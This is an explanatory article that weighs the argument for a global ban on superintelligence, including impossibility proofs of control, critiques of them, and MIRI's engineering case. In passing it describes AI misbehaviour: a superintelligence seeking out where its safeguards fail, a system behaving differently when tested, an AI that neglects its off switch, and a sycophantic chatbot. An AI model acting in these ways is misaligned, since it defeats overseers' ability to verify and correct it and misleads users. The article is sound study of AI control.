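# The argument that superhuman AI cannot be controlled and that only a global ban makes sense

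## The argument, step by step

Advocates of a global ban on superintelligence argue that people could not keep control of an artificial intelligence far more capable than themselves, and that losing control could cause human extinction. They conclude that governments should forbid anyone, anywhere, to build one. Some add that states should enforce the ban by military force if gentler measures fail. The idea has reached legislatures, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom.

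The conclusion depends on a chain of separate claims about computers, probability, value and the behaviour of states. Supporters of a ban do not all accept the same claims, and some people who accept the best-known one, that nobody can control a superintelligence, have stopped well short of calling for a ban.

### The basic concepts

*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in nearly the same way and, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), deliberately left open how anyone would build it. A program that predicts how proteins fold may beat every human at that task, but it is not a superintelligence because its skill is narrow. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has long maintained that control is impossible,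 is happy to keep such programs. He thinks narrow tools could deliver much of the economic benefit of AI, according to Việt Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026).

*Control* is the lasting ability of people to direct, correct or stop an AI system, so operators who can switch a system off today but not next year do not have it. People might seek control through *containment*, which means restricting what the system can reach or affect, whatever its goals, for instance by cutting it off from the internet. Or they might try *alignment*, which means giving the system goals that lead it to do what people want without being restricted. Burden et al. add that alignment is always to somebody's values, whether a person's, an institution's or humanity's, so a system that serves its owner perfectly can still be bad for everyone else.

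An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. The second category includes a comfortable life under machines that nobody can overrule. Most people would not judge this and extinction equally bad, so it matters which one an advocate of the ban has in mind.

### Early history

The worry is about as old as the computer. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers and at some stage to take control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make,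 provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The whole later debate is about that condition. By 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge had raised the possibility of human extinction if people could neither prevent nor confine such a development, so he was already considering prevention as well as containment. All this was speculation, as Burden et al. stress, and the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at or beyond the "visionary fringe".

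### The seven steps

In its full form the argument runs as follows.

1. Superintelligence is possible, and someone will build it unless others prevent it.
2. No safety measure can keep it under control for good.
3. Any chance of failure that persists becomes a certainty given enough time.
4. The loss would be total, so even a small chance of it outweighs the benefits.
5. One builder anywhere is enough to bring the loss on everyone.
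6. Therefore only a global ban is rational.
7. States must back the ban with force.

Premise 1 makes the ban worth discussing. It claims that people could build superintelligence and that other people could stop them. Critics dispute each claim. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, sees no risk that superintelligence is coming. If she is right, a ban would forbid something that does not exist. The AI Futures Project, a research foundation known for its grim forecasts, thinks people can slow the development of superintelligence but not prevent it, so it wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If the group is right, a permanent ban will fail even if the reasons for it are good.

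Without premise 5, a national ban would be enough, since each country could decide which risks to run on its own soil. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They guess that a pact between the two countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next actor caught up. These estimates are about catching up with today's frontier, and the researchers concede that nobody knows how far that frontier is from superintelligence.

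The step from a ban to force (7) also assumes that somebody will cheat or refuse to join, and that inspections, sanctions and control of the chip supply will not stop them. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argued in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in a technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to a ban. If he is right, there would be little need for force. But his argument assumes that governments believe premise 2, and a government that thinks it can control superhuman AI has a strong reason to want it first.

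### From lost control to a ban

Yampolskiy states premise 2 as strongly as anyone. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he concluded that researchers cannot find a safe design among all the possible ones because "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist". He bases this partly on impossibility proofs from computer science and partly on evidence from other disciplines.

Even if Yampolskiy is right that superhuman AI cannot be controlled (premise 2), a ban does not follow. The uncontrolled system might treat people well, a possibility he himself describes in SciTechDaily's *Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), where he compares humanity to babies, who are looked after but not in charge. It might do damage that people survive and repair. Or it might cure diseases for ten thousand years before anything went badly wrong. Premise 2 is true in each case, and a reasonable person could still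 choose to build the system.

To rule them out, an advocate has to show that losing control means losing everything (the first half of premise 4), and that this loss is either inevitable (premise 3) or unacceptable even as a possibility (the second half of premise 4). This shows only that building superhuman AI is a bad idea, so the advocate also needs premise 5 to show that it concerns everyone. The argument also relies on an unlisted assumption that a ban would work well enough, with few enough drawbacks, to be better than delay, licensing or a joint international project.

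Yampolskiy's own record is decent evidence that the gap is real. In the 2024 article he held that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it, but he proposed only mild measures, including "undo" options, transparency, more money for safety research, and a willingness to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on certain types of AI. He said that making AI safer in proportion to effort was a lot better than nothing. By September 2026 he was saying on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that even a pause would not suffice and that the ban must be permanent. His view of control had not changed, so something else must have led him to the stronger conclusion. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* records a similar split. It agrees with Yampolskiy that any solution to alignment could only be probabilistic,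 and for that reason calls for an immediate global pause on frontier development, while Yampolskiy thought probabilistic safety might still be better than nothing.

### Certainty over time and the small chance

Premises 3 and 4 support the ban by separate routes, which people often run together.

The argument from time starts with a *hazard rate*, the probability *h* that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If *h* stays constant, the chance of getting through *n* years safely is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 1% a year, that chance is 37% after a century and about 0.004% after a thousand years. With a lower constant rate, it still falls towards zero, but more slowly. Roman Yampolskiy often reasons this way. When Lex Fridman asked him on his podcast in 2024 how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy civilisation, he replied, "What's the timeframe?" He then compared lasting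 control to a perpetual motion machine. In 2026 he explained that such a "perpetual safety machine" would have to work without a single mistake, however advanced the AI became and whoever hacked or misused it.

The argument holds only if the yearly risk of failure does not shrink towards zero too quickly and people cannot recover from the failure. It does not require knowing the size of that risk.

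The argument from small probabilities does not take time into account. Let *p* be the chance that building superintelligence ends in catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, and *B* the benefit if it does not. Someone who goes by expected value should build it only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). This threshold is 1% if the loss is 99 times the benefit, and 0.1% if it is 999 times the benefit.

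Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make a similar argument without the formula. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and they call even that unacceptable, since the nuclear industry and other fields adopt strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would cause millions of times fewer deaths. Some people inside AI companies give similar figures. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put his own estimate above 10% within the next decade in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Scher and colleagues claim only that developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds a superintelligence, so their argument does not require control to be impossible. Their claim is weaker, and easier to defend, than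 the title of the 2025 book they cite, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, might suggest.

The two arguments lead to different bans. The argument about *p* supports a ban that ends once research has pushed *p* below the threshold, and Scher and colleagues accordingly propose a halt for as long as alignment takes, possibly decades. Under the argument about time, only perfect safety would justify lifting the ban. A good objection to one argument can also leave the other unanswered. Showing that the hazard rate could fall fast enough does not show that the initial risk is worth taking, and cutting the first decade's risk to one in ten thousand does not address the risk over the next ten thousand years.

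Yampolskiy sometimes uses both. Berlinski (2023), in *Is the AI control problem insoluble?*, quotes him as saying that we can hope at best for safer AI, never 100% safe AI, and that this is not good enough for an existential risk. That sets the threshold for *p* at zero, which amounts to treating the loss as infinite.

### Miotti's case for prohibition

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, the non-profit that drafted the British bill. He made his fullest case in September 2026, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. His argument does not depend on unlimited time or on a calculation of odds. He writes that superintelligence would consist of swarms of autonomous systems able to outcompete humanity, "which no human can control". Because such swarms could overpower governments, he argues, a superintelligence developed anywhere threatens every nation and must be banned worldwide.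 He wants a coalition of strong countries, rather than a global regulator, to ban the technology at home and stop anyone else from building it, through bilateral agreements, the West's hold over advanced chips, and "credible deterrence". So he accepts some version of step 7, though he does not say what the deterrent would be.

The weak point is the definition. If superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition, then of course nobody should build it, but the definition cannot settle whether an AI that outperforms people at everything would in fact escape them. That is the question at issue. (The British bill takes a related approach. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it defines superintelligence by a capability to circumvent or disable human authorities.)

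Miotti and his organisation, ControlAI, also waver between saying that superintelligent AI cannot be controlled and saying that people do not know how to control it. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* argues that since "no one can control" superintelligent AIs, whoever wins the race to build one hands control to the machine. Elsewhere on its website, ControlAI writes only that "we do not know how" to control AI vastly more powerful than people, and Miotti (2025), in *The AI Ban We Need*, opened with the same weaker wording. The difference affects his reply to the AI executives who proposed "pacing" the technology in September 2026. He said that slowing down would do nothing about the threat. That holds if control is impossible, but if people merely do not know how to do it yet, extra years are what they need, and the right measure might be a long delay or a ban with conditions for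 lifting it.

Many of Miotti's allies want a ban that could be lifted. He cites an open letter of October 2025 as a sign of momentum, but its signatories asked for a prohibition only until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. Browne signed it, and he makes the cautious claim that no technical means of control is in sight. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, told the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, that it demanded adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

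### Wang's essay

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on X called "Superintelligence is Arriving", VOA reported. Two days earlier a mathematician at Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, made with the company's Claude model. Wang took the proof as a sign that AI is now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field, and that only know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation are still needed. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reports that he considers AI research easier than such a proof, so he expects models will soon be able to do it unaided and build better versions of themselves. His testimony supports premise 1, and he is well placed to judge, but his company profits if investors believe it.

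Wang came close to Yampolskiy's position on control. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control over fully unconstrained self-improvement, or over a system a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Both statements are conditional, and he did not call control impossible. He then diverged from Yampolskiy by rejecting a "handover" of society to AI, saying he strongly believed that a future with more human agency was possible, and asking the industry to depart from its "default path". He also dismissed the idea that superintelligence is inevitable as lazy thinking. The next day, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, he defended Meta's safety record and repeated that "this path is not inevitable".

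Wang did not call for a ban. Common Dreams quotes the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who agreed with the thrust of the essay but noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so. Wang has supported harder measures, though. He co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, as thezvi notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, and that paper proposes that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage.

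Wang did not call for a ban himself, but Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to his essay by calling for one on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders did too, making the argument from small probabilities by citing the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Fithian wanted an international halt, so he proposed to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China. Wang had offered neither an estimate of the odds nor a plan for other countries, and without something like these, his doubts about control are not enough to justify a ban.

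## Proofs that a superintelligence cannot be controlled

Premise 2, that no safety measure can keep a superintelligence under control for good, is usually a prediction, but some writers present it as a theorem. That would make the case for a ban much stronger. People can disagree about how good future safety researchers will be, but no researcher, however good, can do something that has been proved impossible, such as finding the largest prime number. The best-known proof builds on a discovery that Alan Turing made about ordinary computer programs.

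### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one that prints "hello" over and over. It is often harder to tell whether a program will finish. One example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach guessed in 1742 that no such number exists, and mathematicians have spent centuries trying to find out whether he was right. Running the program doesn't help much, because even if it has not stopped after a year, it might still stop the next day.

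In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. Suppose there were such a program, called Halt, which always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". Halt could then be used to write another program, called Contrary, which reads the text of any program, uses Halt to find out what that program does when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if Halt outputs "stops", and stops if Halt outputs "runs forever". Halt is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

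Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question *undecidable* if no single program can answer it correctly for every possible input. The halting problem was one of the first examples. To prove that another question is undecidable, they usually show that a program that could answer it could also be used to solve the halting problem.

### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can always tell whether another program will harm people. A 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues contains the same proof. In the proof, a checker called Harm examines a program and its input before anyone runs it. A second program, Control, blocks the run if Harm finds it harmful and allows it otherwise. The proof that nobody can write Harm has five steps.

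1. Suppose that Harm exists, always finishes, and is right about every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. T is pure calculation with no link to the outside world, so it cannot hurt anyone while it runs. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and only if T stops.
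4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. If the answer is "harmful", T stops. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can, so Harm does not exist.

HaltHarm does harm only if the program T halts. If T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and halts when it finds one, HaltHarm is dangerous only if the conjecture is false. A program that could always tell whether another program is harmful would therefore have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, along with every other mathematical question that can be expressed as whether a program halts.

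The proof is correct, and it shows that every possible checker gives a wrong answer or no answer for at least one program. It does not show that some program defeats every checker. A given program is either harmful or harmless on a given input, and somebody may well be able to work out which. The proof also does not show that a superintelligence would do any harm, since a system that nobody can certify may still behave well forever.

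The Max Planck Society's press release on the result, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, has a much broader title than the theorem supports, although its text correctly describes the finding as the lack of any *single* algorithm.

### Does the theorem apply to a real superintelligence?

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any program, that its input may include any program, and that it has at least one harmful action available. They conclude that containing it is "incomputable".

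The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge that takes the dangers of AI seriously, objected within weeks. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that engineers need to judge only the program they are building, not arbitrary programs, and can write it so that it is easy to check. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. Humans can also simulate any program, given enough time and paper, but they don't use that ability arbitrarily.

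The first half of this reply overlooks that one particular program may run other programs. A web browser runs whatever code a website sends, and no checker can predict in every case what that code will do. Browsers therefore restrict the code's access, so that it can calculate anything but has no means of reading the user's files. Browsers do have security holes, but these are mistakes in particular pieces of code, which programmers find and repair. So a system can be capable of simulating every possible program and still be incapable of a given harmful act. No checker can be reliable for a system that runs arbitrary programs and lets them trigger the harm directly.

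A defender of the theorem can answer that a superintelligence has no separate harmful action to block. The proof uses HarmHumans as a separate step for convenience, but in practice the harm might come through a persuasive message or a flawed design for a medicine, and an AI that can neither write messages nor design anything is hardly worth building. This worry is serious, but it is based on what people know about persuasion and engineering, not on Turing's theorem.

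Alfonseca and colleagues also set the checker an unusually hard task. By their definition, containing a superintelligence requires a strategy that blocks it whenever it would do harm and *lets it act in every other case*. A cautious checker could instead reject whatever it cannot verify. Compilers for many programming languages do this. They reject a program unless they can confirm that, say, it never tries to multiply a name by a number, so they also reject some programs that would have run without trouble. With a time limit, a cautious checker would also always finish.

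Caution makes a checker less useful. One that rejects everything is perfectly safe but useless, and so is a superintelligence in a sealed metal cage with no link to the outside. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and discuss earlier proposals to reduce it, including Yampolskiy's idea of letting an AI answer only yes or no. Whether a cautious checker would ever approve a useful AI is an open question that their theorem does not address.

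They do address *formal verification*, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. They think it works only for narrow classes of program, such as those for train scheduling. They expect a superintelligence to use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input, because people would want its help with problems like epidemics and climate change. The language is not an obstacle. Ordinary software uses such languages too, and the theorem applies equally to it, yet CSER mentions that researchers have formally verified an operating system. The open-ended input is a better reason for doubt, because verification requires a precise description of what the program should do. Researchers had one for the operating system, but nobody has one for "does not harm people" that covers the state of the world.

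Turing's machines also have unlimited memory, whereas a real computer has a finite number of possible states. A checker could in principle follow a program on a real computer until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it must repeat forever. But 300 bits of memory already have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so checking them one by one is hopeless. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with *busy beavers*, the programs that write the most symbols for their size before stopping. The best five-state program they knew of runs for 47,176,870 steps, and the best six-state program for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴. They did not know whether any other five-state program could beat the first. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that none can, using arguments that dealt with whole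 families of programs at once. Mathematicians can therefore sometimes settle cases that cannot be settled by brute force, although the six-state case suggests how quickly the difficulty grows.

Rice's theorem, which generalised Turing's result in 1953, poses a problem for supporters of a ban. It shows that no program can reliably detect any non-trivial property of what other programs do. Alfonseca and colleagues note that being superintelligent is such a property, so people might not even know when a superintelligence had arrived. If undecidability ruled out every method of control, it would also rule out every method of identifying which programs to prohibit. Supporters of a ban would presumably reply that inspectors do not need a perfect test, but safety engineers can make the same argument about control.

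### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

Yampolskiy defends premise 2 at length in *On Controllability of AI*, later published in a journal as *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who distinguishes between "impossible" in the sense of mathematically proven from stated axioms and "impossible" in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy says he is aiming for the first. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and grants that people can fully control something like a noughts-and-crosses program.

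He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

- Under *explicit* control it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under *implicit* control it stops at the first safe place.
- Under *aligned* control it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control it waits for no order, and stops at a gym because it judges that the passenger needs exercise.

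He claims that none of them gives people both safety and control with complete certainty. He argues against explicit control with a paradox modeled on Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the sentence "This sentence is false". If someone orders the AI to disobey, it disobeys by obeying and obeys by disobeying, so it cannot carry out the order.

The argument from the order "Disobey!" proves that no machine can obey every order that can be put into words, which is also true of soldiers and dogs. But a car that responds to "Disobey!" with "I can't do that" and stops whenever its passenger says "stop" is under control in any sense that matters for safety.

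Under delegated control the AI makes the decisions, so by definition people are not in control. Yampolskiy argues that this is also unsafe, taking as his example Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He replies that an idealised humanity millions of steps ahead of ours would in effect be somebody else, with values that conflict with ours, and that it might even decide people should stop having children. This is possible, but it is speculation about a system nobody has built, and he calls the outcome likely without giving evidence.

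The remaining kinds, implicit and aligned control, are the ones most designers would want. Yampolskiy's "proof" against them is a short paragraph that calls them "intermediates" between the extremes, each trading some safety for some control. But two extremes can both be bad without everything in between being bad. Yampolskiy in fact gives opponents of the ban strong support by conceding that developers could find an equilibrium, giving up some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with only a limited degree of risk.

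He poses another dilemma about malicious users. Either they can direct the AI, which is dangerous, or they cannot, in which case everyone else has lost control too. But access can be limited to certain people, as with a bank vault that opens only for two officials with separate keys. The dilemma does not rule out such arrangements, though nobody knows whether they would work with a superintelligence.

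### Unpredictability and unverifiability

Much of the rest of his case borrows impossibility results from other fields. In control theory, a system is *controllable* if outside signals can steer it into any of its possible states, and *observable* if its outputs reveal its internal state. Engineers have methods for finding out which systems have these properties and which don't. *On Controllability of AI* also cites Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that since people cannot model a superintelligence, they cannot control it. Yet a thermostat keeps a room warm enough without modelling the movement of the air. It works by correcting errors, and Ashby himself observed that such a regulator can never be perfect, because it must let an error occur before it can react.

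Yampolskiy argues that people cannot predict every decision of a superintelligence, because if they could, they could make those decisions themselves and would be just as intelligent. That seems right, but safety depends on predicting the outcomes and limits of a system's behavior, which can be possible without predicting each decision. A weak chess player who cannot foresee a strong program's moves can still predict that it will win and that it will never move a rook diagonally. Such predictions are easy in chess because the rules are fixed and the programmers built them in. It is much less clear how to make them for a system that acts in the open world.

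On unverifiability, he argues that any proof of safety needs a checker, which itself needs checking, without end. This is true, and it applies to every proof in mathematics. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* makes a more specific argument from Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. Its example is a self-improving AI, Deep Thought 1.0, that acts only when it can prove the consequences are good. Its goal is to build a more powerful successor, but it cannot prove that everything the successor would prove is true. The theorem does rule out this kind of blanket trust, but it does not stop Deep Thought 1.0 from proving that its successor will never take some particular action, or stop people from justifying trust in both machines with stronger axioms of their own. People would have to accept those axioms without proof,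 as mathematicians already do with theirs.

Yampolskiy's paper also quotes another author's "theorem" that even if somebody has *proved* an AI safe, someone else could remove its safety features and distribute the altered copy. This assumes that people can build and verify a safe AI. It supports a different part of the argument for a ban, namely premise 5, that one careless or malicious builder can endanger everyone.

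Yampolskiy admits that limited space forces him to "cherry-pick quotes" from the fields he surveys, and he invites readers to consult the originals. He announces that he will show the control problem to be unsolvable, but soon afterward says that nobody knows its status with any confidence. The second statement summarizes his evidence better. His complaint that nobody has proved control to be possible either is better supported. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom he quotes, thinks that early failures to solve a problem say little about its difficulty unless they produce a proof of impossibility.

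### Yao's five pillars

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) offers five "pillars of impossibility", each supposedly enough alone to show that nobody can align a highly capable AI. They rest on what Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox. People use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for good behaviour, but to teach an AI those rules they need a full set of examples, which they could produce only if they already knew the rules. The second half is doubtful. People can label photographs of cats without knowing how to define a cat, which is why machine learning is useful. The examples may still leave gaps, but that is a practical problem rather than a contradiction.

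The computational pillar contains the soundest mathematics. Unlike Alfonseca and colleagues, Yao considers AIs with finite inputs, so verification is always possible in principle, and asks how long it takes. Suppose an AI receives values for the *m* true-or-false variables in a logical formula, and acts safely exactly when those values make the formula true. The AI is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every combination of values. A fast way to verify every AI would therefore give us a fast way to recognise every formula that is always true, a problem that computer scientists call *coNP-complete*. One bad input is enough to prove an AI unsafe, but nobody knows a fast method that can always confirm there are none, and most experts doubt that one exists.

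Yao claims that this barrier remains when people tolerate a few errors, and expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion from high-impact systems. However, the proof works only for tolerances below 1 in 2ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits, because a formula that is not always true might fail for just one of its 2ᵐ possible inputs. At a tolerance of one in a billion, the proof covers inputs of up to 29 bits, and a computer can try all 537 million or so of them. The proof does not apply to longer inputs, which can be tested at random instead. About three billion trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, as long as the AI meets the same mix of situations in use as in testing and does not behave differently when people test it. These conditions are demanding, but they are unrelated to coNP-completeness.

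The standard is also strange. Yao calculates that an AI with this error rate, making 1,000 decisions a second, would fail catastrophically about 31 times a year, which assumes that every error is a catastrophe. The standard would be far too lax if that were true, and otherwise the error rate does not measure what people fear.

Yao anticipates the objection that the hardest cases might be rare, and replies that a powerful AI with bad goals would seek out the situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to worry about the worst inputs an AI could face, but the proof is about the worst AI that developers could build. Developers choose which AI to build, and they have no reason to build one around an intractable logical formula.

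The geometric argument has more serious faults. Yao argues that the safe settings of a neural network's parameters have *measure zero*, just as a line has zero area, so a random choice would almost surely miss them. In the proof, Yao defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the parameters, and counts a setting as safe if its margin reaches some minimum. Any setting whose margin exceeds the minimum is therefore surrounded by a region of other safe settings, and such a region does not have measure zero. Yao's own experiment also suggests that the claim is wrong. Of 50,000 simple AI policies sampled at random, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 1%. Yao presents this figure as support for the theorem, although the experiment uses a looser notion of safety, but random sampling should find no members of a set of measure zero.

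A related theorem states that training would never reach the safe settings, even by accident. One of its axioms is that these settings form an extremely thin set, which is the point in dispute. It also assumes that training has no tendency to move towards its target. The lowest point of a bowl also has zero area, but a marble easily rolls to it. A further theorem is meant to extend these results from perfect safety to approximate safety, but its proof requires every AI that meets a loose limit on errors to meet a stricter one too, when only the reverse is true.

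The remaining pillars are looser arguments. The statistical argument is that an AI must see a one-in-a-million disaster to learn to avoid it, which would take millions of real examples. But simulated examples can also work, as they do for pilots who learn to handle engine failures in simulators. The information-theoretic argument is that the rules of safe conduct would not fit into any feasible network, but Yao doesn't estimate the size of the rules or the network. A companion argument assumes that exactly one possible behaviour is safe and then calculates that it makes up a tiny fraction of all behaviours. The same calculation would show that no network can learn to read handwriting, which networks already do. The dynamic pillar is that training for capability tends to erode safety. This might be true of some systems, but it needs to be tested by experiment, and Yao gives only a sketch of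 a proof.

Yao's preprint ends with three options: limiting capability to what people can verify, accepting some risk, or looking for systems that are safe by construction. The third option would make little sense if the five pillars showed that safety was impossible. Yao does not conclude that governments should ban anything.

### Perfect guarantees and adequate safety

The valid proofs rule out certain perfect guarantees, which would exclude failure in every possible case. Engineers almost never have such guarantees, and safety is adequate if the chance of failure is low enough to accept, given what is at stake. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of a smartphone. Nobody can prove that opening an app will not start a chain of events ending in a nuclear launch, yet people use apps without worrying about it. They doubt that this attitude would be appropriate for a superintelligence,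 but they acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

Their 2021 version also contains a concession that the preprint lacks. They write that people could at best accept approximate answers, as programmers do for other undecidable problems, with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". If the rate could really be as small as anyone liked, the theorem would not rule out a very high standard of safety, but they do not show that it could. The theorem does not establish an error rate. A checker that always gives an answer must be wrong about infinitely many programs, since otherwise somebody could attach a finite list of corrections. Those programs might be a negligible share of the total, or they might include the ones that people want to run.

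Haider builds a proposal on this concession. Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict everything an AI will do and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios, and argues that five separate constraints make this unattainable. The definition is so strict that nobody has complete control of a bicycle either. The constraints also differ in strength. The halting problem limits every program that checks other programs, whereas the incorrigibility constraint draws on a flaw in one design. Nate Soares and colleagues, studying how to build AIs that accept being switched off, found that an AI made indifferent to shutdown would put no effort into keeping its off switch working and might build successors without one.

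Haider concludes that people should give up on perfect containment, accept a small error rate, and focus on detecting and correcting unexpected behaviour through continuous monitoring, human oversight, and formal verification where it helps. This is sensible advice for most technologies, but applied to superintelligence it assumes that people would survive the errors and still be able to correct them. Yampolskiy denies this, writing in *On Controllability of AI* that where existential impacts are concerned there is "no such thing as partial safety". His denial is a judgement about how bad and how final a failure would be, which a theorem about programs cannot establish.

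A defender of premise 2 can grant all these replies and still make a less mathematical case. There will never be a universal safety test, so each new AI needs its own safety argument, and a system that rewrites itself needs a new one after every change. Someone also has to define "safe" precisely enough to use in a proof. Despite its criticism, CSER agrees that complex programs can have unintended consequences that nobody foresees in practice.

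A checker that is wrong about only one ordinary program in a million could still be useless against a superintelligence that looks for its errors or designs a successor to exploit one. This makes Yao's worry about the worst case more serious, because a human designer has no reason to choose a hard case, but a superintelligence might. How much more serious depends on whether the superintelligence wants to escape and is free to try, which the proofs do not establish.

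Researchers can also study how difficult control is, not only whether it is possible. Nayebi (2025), of Carnegie Mellon University, models alignment as a problem of reaching agreement between agents. He derives upper and lower bounds and discusses the conditions under which alignment becomes more feasible. Developers could learn from such results which systems to avoid, which is more useful to them than knowing that some conceivable system would defeat every check.

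Yuan (2021) reports Alfonseca's view that AI as intelligent as people would be equivalent to human beings, so asking whether it can be controlled is like asking whether anybody can control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can, but societies get by because most people have some reason to cooperate and the rest are seldom strong enough to overpower everyone else. A superintelligence might lack both limits, depending on how people build it and what they let it do.

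## The engineering case and the evidence from current systems

Most people who expect to lose control of a superintelligence think that today's methods give developers too little control over what an AI ends up doing, and that developers will find this out too late. Their view doesn't rest on a theorem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, made this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem* (Bensinger, Howe and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's view more briefly.

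The case has four steps. Developers train AI rather than design it. Training does not settle what the AI will try to achieve. Safety methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones. The first serious failure may leave nobody alive to try again.

This is a weaker claim than Yampolskiy's. Bensinger and colleagues expect that safe designs exist in principle but think finding one could easily take several generations of researchers. They want a halt at least until scientists agree that building superintelligence would not destroy humanity. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively soon.

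### Training without a blueprint

Programmers write every instruction in ordinary software and can change any of them. A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, which a training program adjusts repeatedly to make the model better at predicting the next word of a text. Further training rewards answers that people rate highly, or chains of reasoning that solve a problem. People write the training program, but they do not choose the numbers and can explain few of them.

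In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares gave the example of a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much. OpenAI could not find the flattery inside the model and delete it, so it gave the model a written instruction to stop. By his account, the instruction largely failed.

Few people dispute that AI is opaque in this way, but some dispute how much it matters. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, reviewed the book's main claims in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He points out that nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows either, which is why people keep discovering security holes in it, yet people still use and shape it. He also thinks developers have much more control over their models than parents have over their children.

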